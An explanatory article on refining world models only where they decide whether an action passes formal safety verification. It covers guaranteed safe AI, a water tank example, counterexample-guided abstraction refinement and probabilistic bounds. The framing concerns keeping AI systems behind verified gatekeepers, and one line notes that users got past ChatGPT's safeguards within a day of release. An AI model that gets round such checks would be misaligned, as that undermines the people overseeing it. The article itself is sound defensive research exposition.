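# Refining a world model only where it decides whether an action is safe

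## What a loose safety bound is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers use it on chip designs and aircraft controllers, where testing alone could miss too many faults. The proof is always about a simplified model of the system and its surroundings. If the simplification is cautious, people can trust a proof that an action is safe, but they may be unable to prove that a harmless action is safe. Targeted refinement is an attempt to fix this by improving only the parts of the model that the verdict on the action depends on.

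### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

The problem matters more now that some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a family of such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that the usual practice of testing a system and letting people try to break it misses flaws, and point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They want a quantitative guarantee, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

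The *world model* is a mathematical description of what may happen after an action. Formally, it takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A single distribution can represent chance, such as a valve that sticks one time in ten. The set also represents uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, since it may not be known whether the valve sticks one time in ten or one in fifty. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and unlike chance, it shrinks as data comes in. *World Models* (2026), a survey of models that machines learn from experience, traces it to situations that the training data cover poorly.

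The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, often by limiting the probability of harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British government research programme, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against doing nothing.

The *verifier* is the procedure that computes a bound from the world model and checks it against the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 requires a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure never exceeds the computed one. These guarantees are relative to the world model, so a proof from a mistaken model may not hold in the real world.

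The Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified gatekeeper. By May 2026 its director, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and had shifted the programme towards building tools for modelling and proof and making society more resilient. Loose bounds are a problem for those tools too, whoever uses them.

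### Why the model allows too much

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. An over-approximation is a simplified model that includes every real behaviour and possibly some unreal ones. It is preferable because if none of its behaviours leads to harm, no real behaviour does either, though the converse may not hold. A model that leaves out real behaviours doesn't support this inference, because one of the omitted behaviours may be harmful.

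A path to harm found in an abstraction may not exist in the original system. An abstraction here is an over-approximation that groups many detailed states into one coarse state. *Exploiting Hierarchy in the Abstraction-Based Verification of Statecharts Using SMT Solvers* (2017), which concerns a type of diagram for designing control software, explains that any requirement that holds in the abstraction also holds in the original system, but a path to a violation still has to be checked against the original. A path to harm that exists only in the abstraction is called a spurious counterexample.

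Over-approximation can also handle things that nobody can model well, such as people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them. This doesn't require accurate psychology, but the set will include behaviour that the person would never show, and the action has to be safe against that too.

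They also note that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system operates. So the model can be coarse in places from the outset, but it is difficult to know which places.

### The water tank

Suppose a controller requests a higher water level in a tank, and the harm to avoid is an overflow. The tank overflows only if water surges in while the relief valve is stuck shut. The engineers don't know exactly how likely a surge is, or how likely the valve is to be stuck during one. They know even less about demand downstream, but a separate reservoir absorbs changes in demand, so these don't affect whether the tank overflows.

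| Quantity | Range in the world model | Affects overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a surge | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes |
| Probability that the valve is stuck, given a surge | 0.02 to 0.30 | Yes |
| Downstream demand | Very wide | No |

The probability of an overflow is the surge probability times the valve probability. The valve probability is already conditional on a surge, so multiplying them does not assume that the two are independent. The product grows with both factors, so the low ends of their ranges give the lower bound, 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the high ends give the upper bound, 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The specification allows an overflow probability of at most 0.005, called the *threshold*.

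Ranges like these are standard. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that move between states with probabilities known only as intervals. It resolves the intervals adversarially, meaning a guarantee must hold even if an opponent chooses the probability within each interval.

### Pass, fail and undecided

An action passes if the upper bound on harm is at or below the threshold, because then even the worst case in the model is acceptable. It fails if the lower bound is above the threshold, because then even the best case is unacceptable. Otherwise, the verdict is *undecided*. The tank's verdict is undecided because the threshold of 0.005 lies between the lower bound of 0.0002 and the upper bound of 0.015. A controller that may act only on a pass has to leave the water where it is.

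The same sorting appears in work on physical systems. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) divides the possible starting states of a randomly disturbed system into those that meet a requirement, those that violate it and those that remain undecided. It compares each state's lowest and highest probability of meeting the requirement with a threshold. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three groups for systems whose behaviour must first be learned from noisy data. Its probability intervals have to be wide enough to cover both the error in learning and the error from grouping states together.

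How accurate a bound has to be depends on the *margin*, which is the threshold minus the true value. Suppose the true surge probability is 0.02 and the valve sticks in a tenth of surges. The true overflow probability is then 0.002 and the margin is 0.003, but the upper bound overshoots the true value by 0.013. An action passes if its upper bound is at or below the threshold. Subtracting the true value from both sides shows that the overshoot must be no larger than the margin. An action with a wide margin can therefore pass with a crude model, while an action that only just meets the specification needs an accurate model.

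Whoever computes the verdict doesn't know the true value. If the surge probability were 0.04 and the valve stuck in a quarter of surges, the true probability would be 0.01, twice what the specification allows, and the margin would be −0.005. The verifier would still return the same bounds, so "undecided" doesn't mean "probably fine".

In the safe case, 0.015 is a *loose bound*, meaning that it is correct but far enough from the true value to leave a safe action undecided. Whether a bound is loose depends on the threshold as well as on the model. With a threshold of 0.02, the action would pass under the same bound. Dutreix and Coogan similarly observe that one of their abstractions with a small error can leave much more undecided than one with a large error, depending on where the threshold falls.

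A *vacuous bound* is correct but rules nothing out. If the engineers had entered 0 to 1 for both the surge and the valve, the verifier would have computed an overflow probability of at most 1. Dutreix and Coogan remark that one can always build a trivial abstraction like this by letting every transition probability range from 0 to 1. Building it requires no knowledge of the system.

A wrong bound is more serious than a loose one. Suppose surges have a probability of 0.05 and the valve sticks in half of them, so the engineers' range of 0.02 to 0.30 was too optimistic. The true overflow probability is then 0.025, and the supposed upper bound of 0.015 is false. Refinement removes possibilities from the model without removing the true one. It can tighten a loose or vacuous bound, but it cannot correct a model that already excludes the truth, and careless narrowing can easily produce such a model.

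### What looseness costs

A loose bound lets no harm through, but it also blocks safe actions, which limits what the system can do. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this effect for robots that plan from camera images. A neural network called an encoder compresses what the robot observes into a list of numbers, and a safety filter uses that list to accept or refuse each proposed action. The filter treats two situations the same if they look alike after compression, even if the action is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

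To measure this, they took recorded actions with known outcomes and grouped similar ones into cells. Some cells contain both safe and dangerous actions, and a filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse the dangerous ones without also refusing the safe ones. They call the share of safe actions in these mixed cells the overlap, and they proved that such a filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to accept none of the recorded dangerous ones. For example, if 300 of 1,000 safe actions were in mixed cells, the filter would have to refuse at least 30% of safe actions.

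The filters they would actually deploy are finer than this and can decide differently within a cell. Their guarantee is statistical, capping the probability of accepting a dangerous action. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs under the same cap in a navigation task. The design with a separate encoder, trained only to predict safety, had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. How well each encoder separated safe from dangerous situations therefore affected how much the robot got done under the same guarantee.

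### Refining everything, or only what decides the verdict

A loose bound can be tightened by refining only the parts of the model that affect it. For the tank, if an inspection showed that the valve sticks in at most a tenth of surges, the upper bound on overflow would fall from 0.015 to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the action would pass. The engineers would not need to narrow the range for surges. Surveying demand would waste money, because the upper bound would still be 0.015 even if they knew demand exactly.

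The waste is tolerable with only three quantities, but it grows quickly in larger models. If a model divides each of ten variables into intervals, halving every interval multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Dutreix and Coogan tested a selective approach on a system with two variables and two stable resting points. One requirement was that whenever the system entered a certain region, it should have at least an 80% chance of staying there for two more steps. Their algorithm scored each cell by how much it might contribute to the undecided verdicts, and split only the high scorers. After 12 rounds and just under two hours, less than 13% of the domain was undecided. Their earlier method, which split every undecided cell in every round, still had 21% undecided after 11 rounds and nearly three hours. The test covered only one small system, and the earlier method was already somewhat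 selective because it left decided cells alone.

When they checked a different requirement on the same system, the algorithm produced a very different division into cells. Which parts of a model deserve detail therefore depends on both the model and the specification. They acknowledge that a model refined for one requirement suits cases where people know the requirement in advance, and that a method with uniform error guarantees is better for checking many different requirements.

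In the tank example, one range in three must be refined to decide whether actions are safe, and the rest can stay coarse. Whether the share that needs refining remains small in a large model depends on what makes the bound loose. For world models meant to check general AI systems, it is disputed whether the share would remain small.

Three tools can find the parts that matter. Counterexample-guided refinement, as *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes, starts from a very imprecise model and subdivides its states to eliminate spurious counterexamples until a proof succeeds. Branch and bound cuts the domain into pieces and bounds each piece separately. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that it cuts further only where a false alarm arises. Experiments supply facts that no computation can, such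 as how often the valve sticks. Engineers can choose which experiments to run by the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before.

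## Finding out why an action does not pass

Which of these tools will help depends on why the bound is high, so diagnosis comes before refinement. Splitting the model more finely can't show how often the tank's valve sticks, and testing the valve won't help if the verifier's calculation leaves the valve out. A sensible order is to look for a real violation, then check the computation, and only then decide which unknowns are worth investigating.

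### Looking for a real violation first

The action may actually be unsafe. In that case, no correct refinement can make it pass, because every correct upper bound is at least as high as the true value, which is above the threshold. If a refined model does let the action pass, a refinement has wrongly excluded the true behavior from the model.

Engineers call the search for a violation "falsification". *D4+* (2025), a paper on dangerous driving manoeuvres, describes the usual method. Engineers define a function that turns negative when the system breaks the requirement, then use optimisation to minimise it over the possible inputs and starting conditions. A single negative value shows that the system can break the requirement, and finding one may be easier than proving that it never does.

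The neural network verifier described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first searches for a violation, then computes a quick bound, and splits the domain only if neither settles the question. Skipping the search can waste a lot of computation. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write computer-checked proofs, warns that a system that assumes every target is provable will use up its whole budget on a false one. Maestro's agents can therefore claim that a target is false, but the system accepts the claim only with a computer-checked proof.

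A path to harm found in an abstraction may be spurious, so engineers have to replay it in the detailed model. If the specification limits the probability of harm, a single path to harm is not a violation. For example, engineers already know that a surge with a stuck valve floods the tank. To show a violation, they need evidence that this happens with a probability above 0.005. The upper bound of 0.015 isn't enough, because it only describes a case they haven't ruled out. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove the action safe either, because it may have missed one.

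### Four causes of a high bound

If no violation turns up, the cause may be any of these, or several at once.

| Cause | How it raises the bound | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping of states | Every state in a group gets the worst behaviour of any of them | Computation: split the group |
| Approximation in the verifier | An easier, more cautious calculation replaces an exact one | Computation: use a tighter method |
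| Epistemic uncertainty | The worst value not yet ruled out enters the bound | Data |
| Chance | Harm has this probability even when everything is known | A different action or threshold |

Suppose the tank's valve sticks mainly in freezing weather, but the world model groups all days together. The bound of 0.30 then applies in July too. If the records already distinguish the seasons, splitting the days by season lowers the July bound without new tests.

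Suppose the verifier relies only on the fact that an overflow can't be more likely than the surge that causes it, instead of multiplying the two probabilities. Its upper bound is then 0.05. Valve tests can't change this bound, because the valve isn't in the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities lowers the bound to 0.015 without any new tests.

Approximations in real verifiers are harder to spot. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, study models that give a separate probability range to each region the system might enter next. In one of their examples, the system has at least a one in five chance of landing in one of two particular regions. No disturbance guarantees that it will land in a specific one of them, so the lower limit for each is zero, and the model allows both probabilities to be zero at once. Limits on the combined probability of groups of regions exclude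 this case, which can't occur in the real system. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that their richer models give tighter guarantees without splitting any regions, though these models often need more memory and sometimes more computing time.

Chance and ignorance can look alike, and one quantity can involve both. In the levee example of *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), the highest future water level depends on chance, and the engineers also don't know its exact distribution. More records would narrow that distribution without removing the chance of a flood. Likewise, in the unsafe case from earlier, the tank's overflow probability stays at 0.01 however well anyone knows the figures behind it. The remaining options are to do something else, such as repairing the valve before raising the water, or to accept more risk.

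An interval's width often has several causes, and the width doesn't show how much each contributed. The intervals of Jackson and colleagues, for example, combine learning error with grouping error. Bahmani and colleagues point out that over-approximation can even add transitions that never occurred in the sampled data.

Engineers can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. They can run a tighter verifier on the same model, then split groups without adding data. If neither lowers the bound enough, they should investigate the unknowns. Computation comes first because it usually costs less than an experiment and cannot cause a flood.

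### Setting each unknown to its best value

We can test whether an unknown matters by supposing that an investigation has found the most favourable value in its range, leaving the other unknowns unchanged and recomputing the upper bound.

| Set to its best value | Upper bound on overflow | At or below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 | No |
| Valve (0.02) | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | Yes |
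| Surge (0.01) | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 | Yes |
| Downstream demand | 0.015 | No |
| All three | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | Yes |

As expected, demand doesn't change the bound. A favorable finding about either the valve or surges could produce a pass, but the test doesn't show whether the finding will be favorable. In the safe case from earlier, learning the true surge probability of 0.02 would bring the bound only to 0.006, whereas learning the true valve probability would produce a pass. Which to investigate also depends on cost and on how likely each result is, which a later section covers.

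The last row is the lower bound, since multiplication is exact here. If that bound had been above the threshold, no data consistent with the model could have made the action pass.

The idea dates back to at least 2005. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities* (2017) cites work from 2005 and 2006 on "pinching", which means narrowing one uncertain input to see how the result changes. Analysts of nuclear plants use a related measure called risk reduction worth. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) defines it as the original probability of an accident divided by its probability when the probability of one event is set to 0. This measures the value of a perfect component rather than of a favourable discovery. Setting the probability of either surges or valve failures to 0 makes overflow impossible, so analysts couldn't use the measure to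 distinguish between them.

Another common approach is to refine the unknown to which the result is most sensitive, but more data on a different unknown can help more. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle delivering a package across five types of terrain, each with its own unknown chance of slipping. The expected journey time was most sensitive to the fourth terrain, but the vehicle already had 60 samples from there and only 12 from the first. One more sample from the first terrain was expected to cut the upper bound on journey time by 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for one more from the fourth. The third terrain had no effect because the route never crossed it.

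The size of a model's errors is also a poor guide. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built models of a small grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were on irrelevant details, such as the position of a distracting object, but only 37% of the time with the model whose errors were mostly on details that mattered to the task, such as the position of the key. A colour that was irrelevant in one task distinguished the goal from a hazard in another, so engineers have to repeat the diagnosis when the specification changes.

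In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the error common to all candidate actions from the error in how the actions differ, then replaced one part at a time with the truth. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, yet in six of those 14, correcting the smaller part led to better choices. In a separate study of another model, correcting the common part worked better in two settings. Neither result settles which errors matter for a safety verdict, because an error shared by every action may do little harm to a ranking but can easily push all of them across a fixed threshold. The method of correcting one part and recomputing does carry over to safety verdicts.

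### Unknowns that matter only together

Testing one unknown at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose the tank has two inlets, and the world model doesn't specify which one the operators will open. The verifier has to assume they will open the worse one. For each inlet, the probability of an overflow if the operators open it could be anything from 0.001 to 0.015.

The upper bound is 0.015. Setting only the first inlet to its best value doesn't lower it, because the operators might open the second, and setting only the second doesn't lower it either. Under the test, both inlets would seem as irrelevant as demand, although setting both to their best values would lower the bound to 0.001.

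*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments, calls the failure to capture joint effects the crucial limitation of every approach that varies one unknown at a time. Such approaches also cover little of the space of possible values when there are many unknowns. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which concerns a battery model, reports that with ten unknowns, a sphere enclosing all the points tested would fill only about 0.25% of that space.

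Running the test backwards as well partly solves this problem. The backward test starts with every unknown at its best value and returns one at a time to its full range. With the two inlets, returning either one raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.015, so both matter. But the backward test can also miss unknowns that matter. In the original tank, the bound is 0.003 when the valve returns to its full range and 0.001 when surges do. The action passes both times because the best value for either unknown is enough, so neither looks necessary. Running both tests catches both examples but can still miss larger combinations, and ten unknowns have 1,024 possible subsets. It therefore makes sense to remove unknowns that can't affect the outcome for structural reasons, such as demand, before trying combinations.

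### Diagnosing a learned world model

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, developed a way to diagnose world models that generate video. Such a model takes camera images and a proposed action and generates a video, called a rollout, of what would follow. A planner compares the rollouts and chooses an action. Kim and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

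Their method, CURE, computes a certificate that compares the planner with each fixed action it could have taken every time instead:

certificate = predicted gain over the fixed action − (model error × support gap)

Support means how well the training data cover the actions in question. The gap is large when the planner and the fixed action differ on actions that the data rarely contain. For example, with a predicted gain of 0.10 and a model error of 0.05, a gap of 1 gives a certificate of 0.05, while a gap of 4 gives −0.10. The model passes if no certificate falls below zero by more than a set tolerance. The name stands for certify, upweight, rollout and explore, though the steps run in a different order:

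1. Certify. Compute the certificates for three versions of the model: one with ordinary training, one with extra weight on rarely recorded actions, and one trained further on the actions that the planner favours. If none passes, go to step 2; otherwise go to step 3.
2. Explore. Find poorly covered actions that the model predicts the planner would beat. Carry them out, concentrating on those with the most recordings missing, then retrain and return to step 1.
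3. Upweight. Among the versions that pass, keep the one whose lowest certificate is highest.
4. Rollout. In each scene, list the actions whose predicted scores are within twice the model error of the top score. If there is only one, take it. If any are poorly covered, go back to step 2. Otherwise generate more rollouts and try more candidate actions, and collect data if the computing budget runs out first.

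Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated ball kicked through gusts of wind, a simulated robot arm, and a robot pushing blocks on a table, both in simulation and on real video. They varied support by changing what share of the training clips departed from a default action. These are the average regrets over four of their five set-ups:

| Method | 0.5% of clips | 5% of clips | 25% of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
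| Ordinary model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| Upweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| New clips only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Cautious rule using ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

CURE called for new clips only at the lowest support, so that row otherwise matches the ordinary model. Where the clips came from also mattered. In the simulated table task, 300 clips chosen to fill the gaps cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 more from the original source cut it only to 0.38.

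More computation couldn't make up for the missing data. In the same task, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the regret of the third version of the model from 0.39 to 0.18 at 5%, but at 0.5% it didn't help the ordinary model, whose regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. More rollouts average out random noise but not the model's errors.

The certificate also picked out good decisions. In the simulated table task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06 against 0.38 for the rest. Choosing the same share by how closely the generated video matched the real one favored worse decisions, with a regret of 0.49 against 0.26 for the others.

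A passing certificate does not prove that an action is safe, because it relies on estimates of error and support and compares actions with one another rather than with a limit on harm. If every available action risked flooding the tank, the planner could pass by choosing the least bad one. CURE is more useful here as a worked example of deciding between computation and data.

### Paying for the wrong remedy

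Work based on a wrong diagnosis can leave the bound unchanged. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Its software learns a model from samples and computes a lower bound on the probability that a controller succeeds, so higher is better and 0 is vacuous. The paper compares separate probability ranges for each region with a version that adds limits on blocks of regions, using the same states. The columns give the number of samples for each state and action.

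| Temperature-control task | Probability ranges | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, reach a target | Separate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One variable, reach a target | With blocks | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.738 |
| Two variables, stay safe | Separate | 0.768 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| Two variables, stay safe | With blocks | 0.767 | 0.973 | 0.997 |

In the first task, a team using separate ranges could have collected a hundred times more data without getting any action to pass. One reason is that each sample stands for a small area of possible outcomes, to allow for differences between states in the same group. If that area crosses the border between two regions, the verifier can count the sample toward a block containing both but not toward either region alone, however many samples there are.

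Changing the representation alone wasn't enough either, since the bound was still 0 with 1,000 samples. Causes, like unknowns, can be joint, so a team that tried each remedy separately might have given up on both. In the second task, all of the improvement came from more data. This was more typical, since only two of the ten systems gained much from blocks.

The opposite mistake is to keep computing when the data are missing, as with the extra rollouts at low support. A remedy can also make results worse. In the task where a robot arm pushes a block, giving more weight to rare actions raised regret at the two higher levels of support, and CURE kept the ordinary model.

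Before collecting data, engineers can set every unknown to its best value at once and run their current verifier. If the verifier uses the crude rule that an overflow is no more likely than a surge, the tank's bound would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, which is still twice the threshold. No result within the current ranges could therefore produce a pass under that rule. Multiplying the same best values gives 0.0002, which is well below the threshold, so the obstacle is the rule rather than the probability of an overflow. The engineers should replace the rule before they test any valves.

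## Refining an abstraction from its false alarms

When a bound is too high because the model groups states too coarsely, engineers have to decide which groups to split. They can use a false alarm to decide, by replaying its path to harm in the detailed model. If the path fails there, the step where it fails shows where the abstraction has lost a detail that matters. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) keeps splitting groups this way until the verifier either proves the action safe or finds a real path to harm.

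### The refinement loop

Engineers already used false alarms to refine models in the 1990s, but the main method could only include a variable in full or leave it out. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, introduced a version that adds detail to a variable by degrees. It works like this:

1. Build the abstraction. Put two detailed states in the same group if no condition in the design or the specification distinguishes them. Let one group lead to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second.
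2. Check the abstraction. If it contains no path to harm, neither does the detailed model, and the action passes.
3. Replay the path. Take the detailed starting states in the path's first group, find every state they can reach in one step, and keep those that belong to the second group. Continue along the path. If any state is left at the end, the harm is real.
4. Find the break. If no state is left at some point, the path is spurious. The last group that still had a state left is the one to split.
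5. Split that group and return to step 2.

The detailed states in the group fall into three kinds. The replay reaches the *dead-end* states, but they have no step into the next group on the path. The *bad* states have such a step, but the replay can't reach them. The *irrelevant* states have no such step, and the replay can't reach them either. The false alarm arose because the abstraction allowed the system to arrive at a dead-end state and leave from a bad one. Putting the dead-end and bad states in different groups removes the path.

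The first step can already greatly reduce the number of cases to check. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) has an example with two variables, x and y, that can each be 0, 1 or 2, for nine combinations in total. The design only tests whether x equals y, whether x is less than y and whether y is 2, so it is enough to begin with five groups, each containing the combinations that give the same test results.

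Some specifications require something good to happen eventually, and a counterexample is a loop in which it never happens. For example, if a model of a traffic light groups green and yellow as "go", the modeled light can stay on "go" forever, although the real light always turns red. The verifier can check such a loop by replaying it a limited number of times. If the smallest group in the loop has five states, six visits to that group must include the same state twice, and the steps between those two visits form a real loop.

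The procedure always ends on a finite model, because each split adds a group and there can't be more groups than detailed states. But by the time it ends, it may have almost as many groups as detailed states.

### A tank with ten states

Suppose the tank's specification forbids overflow altogether, so probabilities don't matter for now. The controller tests the relief valve before each fill and shuts the inlet when the tank is full. In this simplified model, the valve can't jam during a fill. The abstraction starts with five groups, one for each phase of operation.

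| Group | Detailed state | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1: low demand | 2, 3 |
| Idle | 2: high demand | 1, 3 |
| Filling | 3: valve works | 6 |
| Filling | 4: valve stuck shut | 10 |
| Filling | 5: valve stuck open | 8, 9 |
| Full | 6: inlet shut | 8, 9 |
| Full | 7: inlet open | 10 |
| Draining | 8: low demand | 1 |
| Draining | 9: high demand | 2 |
| Overflow | 10 | None |

The tank starts idle. In the abstraction, Idle leads to Filling and Filling leads to Overflow, so the verifier raises an alarm. The replay starts from states 1 and 2 and reaches state 3, which leads only to state 6. The path therefore breaks in Filling, where state 3 is a dead end, state 4 is bad and state 5 is irrelevant. The engineers separate state 3 from states 4 and 5.

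The next alarm goes from Idle to Filling with a working valve, then to Full, and then to Overflow. The replay stops at state 6, which leads only to Draining. State 6 is a dead end and state 7 is bad, so the engineers split Full to separate them. In the third check, Overflow is unreachable and the action passes.

The final abstraction has seven groups. The engineers never split Idle or Draining, the only groups whose states differ by demand. If the model distinguished 1,000 levels of demand instead of two, it would have 2,006 detailed states, and the proof would still need only seven groups.

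States 4 and 7 remain in the model and lead to an overflow, but the proof works because the tank never enters them. If the controller skipped the valve test, states 1 and 2 could lead to state 4, the first replay would reach Overflow, and no splitting of states would remove the path.

### The first experiments

Clarke and colleagues compared their program with an existing method, using four public designs and three industrial ones. The existing method removes variables that can't affect the specification, much as an engineer might drop demand from the overflow calculation. In the table, "simplified" means that the program's starting abstraction left out some or all of a variable's detail.

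| Design | Variables | Simplified | Times faster | Reduction in memory for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigamax | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.2-fold |
| Guidance | 40 | 34–39 | 1.2 | 2.9-fold |
| Waterpress | 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 39-fold |
| PCI bus | 50 | 12–13 | 4.3 | 2.6-fold |
| Industrial 1 | 72 | 50 | 11 | 4.0-fold |
| Industrial 2 | 101 | 84 | 15 | 3.5-fold |
| Industrial 3 | 190 | 173 | 41 | 6.5-fold |

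The program could simplify about 90% of the variables in the largest design, but only about 25% of those in the PCI bus, a circuit that connects the parts of a computer. Building the model often took more memory than before, but checking it always took less.

They also tried the method on a much larger design, a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, to check that its parts exchanged data correctly. People had already made the design much smaller by hand.

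| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Full design | About 61,500 lines of code |
| After leaving out three units by hand | About 4,000 registers |
| After removing the data path by hand | About 500 latches, or 350 variables |
| After automatic abstraction | 144 of the 350 variables simplified |

Two leading verifiers couldn't handle the version with 500 latches (circuit elements that each store one bit). The new program needed only three refinements, and it found a bug that nobody had noticed. This is good evidence that the loop can succeed where checking everything in full fails, but weaker evidence that it can find the right level of detail without help, because engineers used their own knowledge of what was relevant to cut 4,000 registers to 500. The program also left about 200 variables in full detail.

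### Why the coarsest split is hard to find

There are often several ways to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones, and the best is usually the one that creates the fewest groups. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the separation with the fewest groups is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

This is difficult partly because their method divides each variable's values separately, so a cut made to separate two states runs through the whole group. In one of their examples, a group covers three values of each of two variables. One correct split creates six groups and another creates four.

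The problem is hard because irrelevant states can be grouped with either dead-end or bad states. Suppose a pressure reading can be low (dead-end), medium (irrelevant) or high (bad). Medium can share a group with low or with high, but low and high can't share one. With many values, choosing which to combine is like seating guests at as few tables as possible when everyone at a table must know everyone else. The proof translates a version of this seating problem into the splitting problem. Clarke and colleagues add that even getting reliably close to the best answer is probably infeasible.

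If there are no irrelevant states, one split is coarser than all the others, and a fast algorithm finds it. For each variable, the algorithm compares two values at a time. If swapping one value for the other ever changes whether a state is a dead end, the algorithm must separate them; otherwise it keeps them together.

In practice, they treat the irrelevant states as bad and run this algorithm. This always removes the false alarm, but it may create more groups than necessary. In the tank example, this rule put state 5 with state 4, although leaving it with state 3 would have worked equally well. Even choosing the coarsest split in every round wouldn't guarantee the smallest final model, since a finer early split can prevent several later alarms.

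### Refining only part of the model

Software verifiers often define groups by facts, such as whether a program holds a lock. Tracking one more yes-or-no fact everywhere can double the number of groups, so tracking each fact only where it helps takes less computation.

*Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) did this by building the abstraction as a tree of the program's possible steps. When an alarm turns out to be false, the method works backwards from the harm to the first point it finds from which the remaining steps can't all happen. It adds the missing fact from that point onwards and keeps its results for the rest of the tree.

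Their example is a program that must never take a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. On one of the program's two branches, the false alarm disappears once the verifier tracks whether the variables *new* and *old* are equal. On the other, the verifier has to track whether the variable *got_lock* is zero. It doesn't have to track both facts on either branch.

They tested the method on six C programs, most of them device drivers, which let an operating system control hardware. A serial driver of 370 lines needed 28 facts in total but never more than 18 at any point, and the check took 4.42 seconds. A floppy-disk driver of 6,473 lines needed only five facts and took 2.05 seconds. The number of facts and the checking time therefore depended more on what the specification required than on the program's length. In three of the six programs, some point needed every fact, so the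 local approach tracked as many facts there as a global one would have.

These proofs optimistically assumed that unknown library functions don't change any of the tracked facts. If one of those functions does, the model leaves out real behaviour and a pass may be wrong. The replay can't detect this, because it only compares the abstraction with the detailed model.

A second way to keep refinement local is to take the new facts from the proof that the alarm is false. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) aimed for abstractions that contain only the relationships between current values that the correctness proof needs at each point in a program.

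The technique uses interpolants. An interpolant for an impossible path is a series of facts, one for each point along the path. The first is "true", which assumes nothing, and the last is "false", which means the path can't reach that point. Each fact must follow from the one before it and the step between them, and can include only quantities that appear both earlier and later on the path. For the tank's first false alarm, the series could be "true" while idle, "the valve works" while filling, and "false" at the overflow. The middle fact can't include demand unless the later steps also involve it.

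In *Lazy Abstraction with Interpolants* (2006), McMillan added these facts only along the path that raised the alarm. On a small set of device drivers, his program was up to about 100 times faster than the earlier tool. One reason is that the earlier tool computed everything it could about its tracked facts after each step, while his computed only facts strong enough to rule out the path.

### Counterexamples with probabilities

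If the specification limits the probability of harm, a counterexample usually has to contain more than one path. Suppose the limit is 0.005, and an abstraction of the tank has three paths to an overflow, one for each hour of a fill, each with a probability of 0.002. Any two of them have a total probability of 0.004, which is within the limit. All three have a total probability of 0.006, so the counterexample is the whole set.

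The model may also contain choices, such as which inlet the operators open. The probability of harm then depends on the strategy, a rule that settles every choice. A counterexample is a strategy and a set of paths whose combined probability under that strategy is above the threshold.

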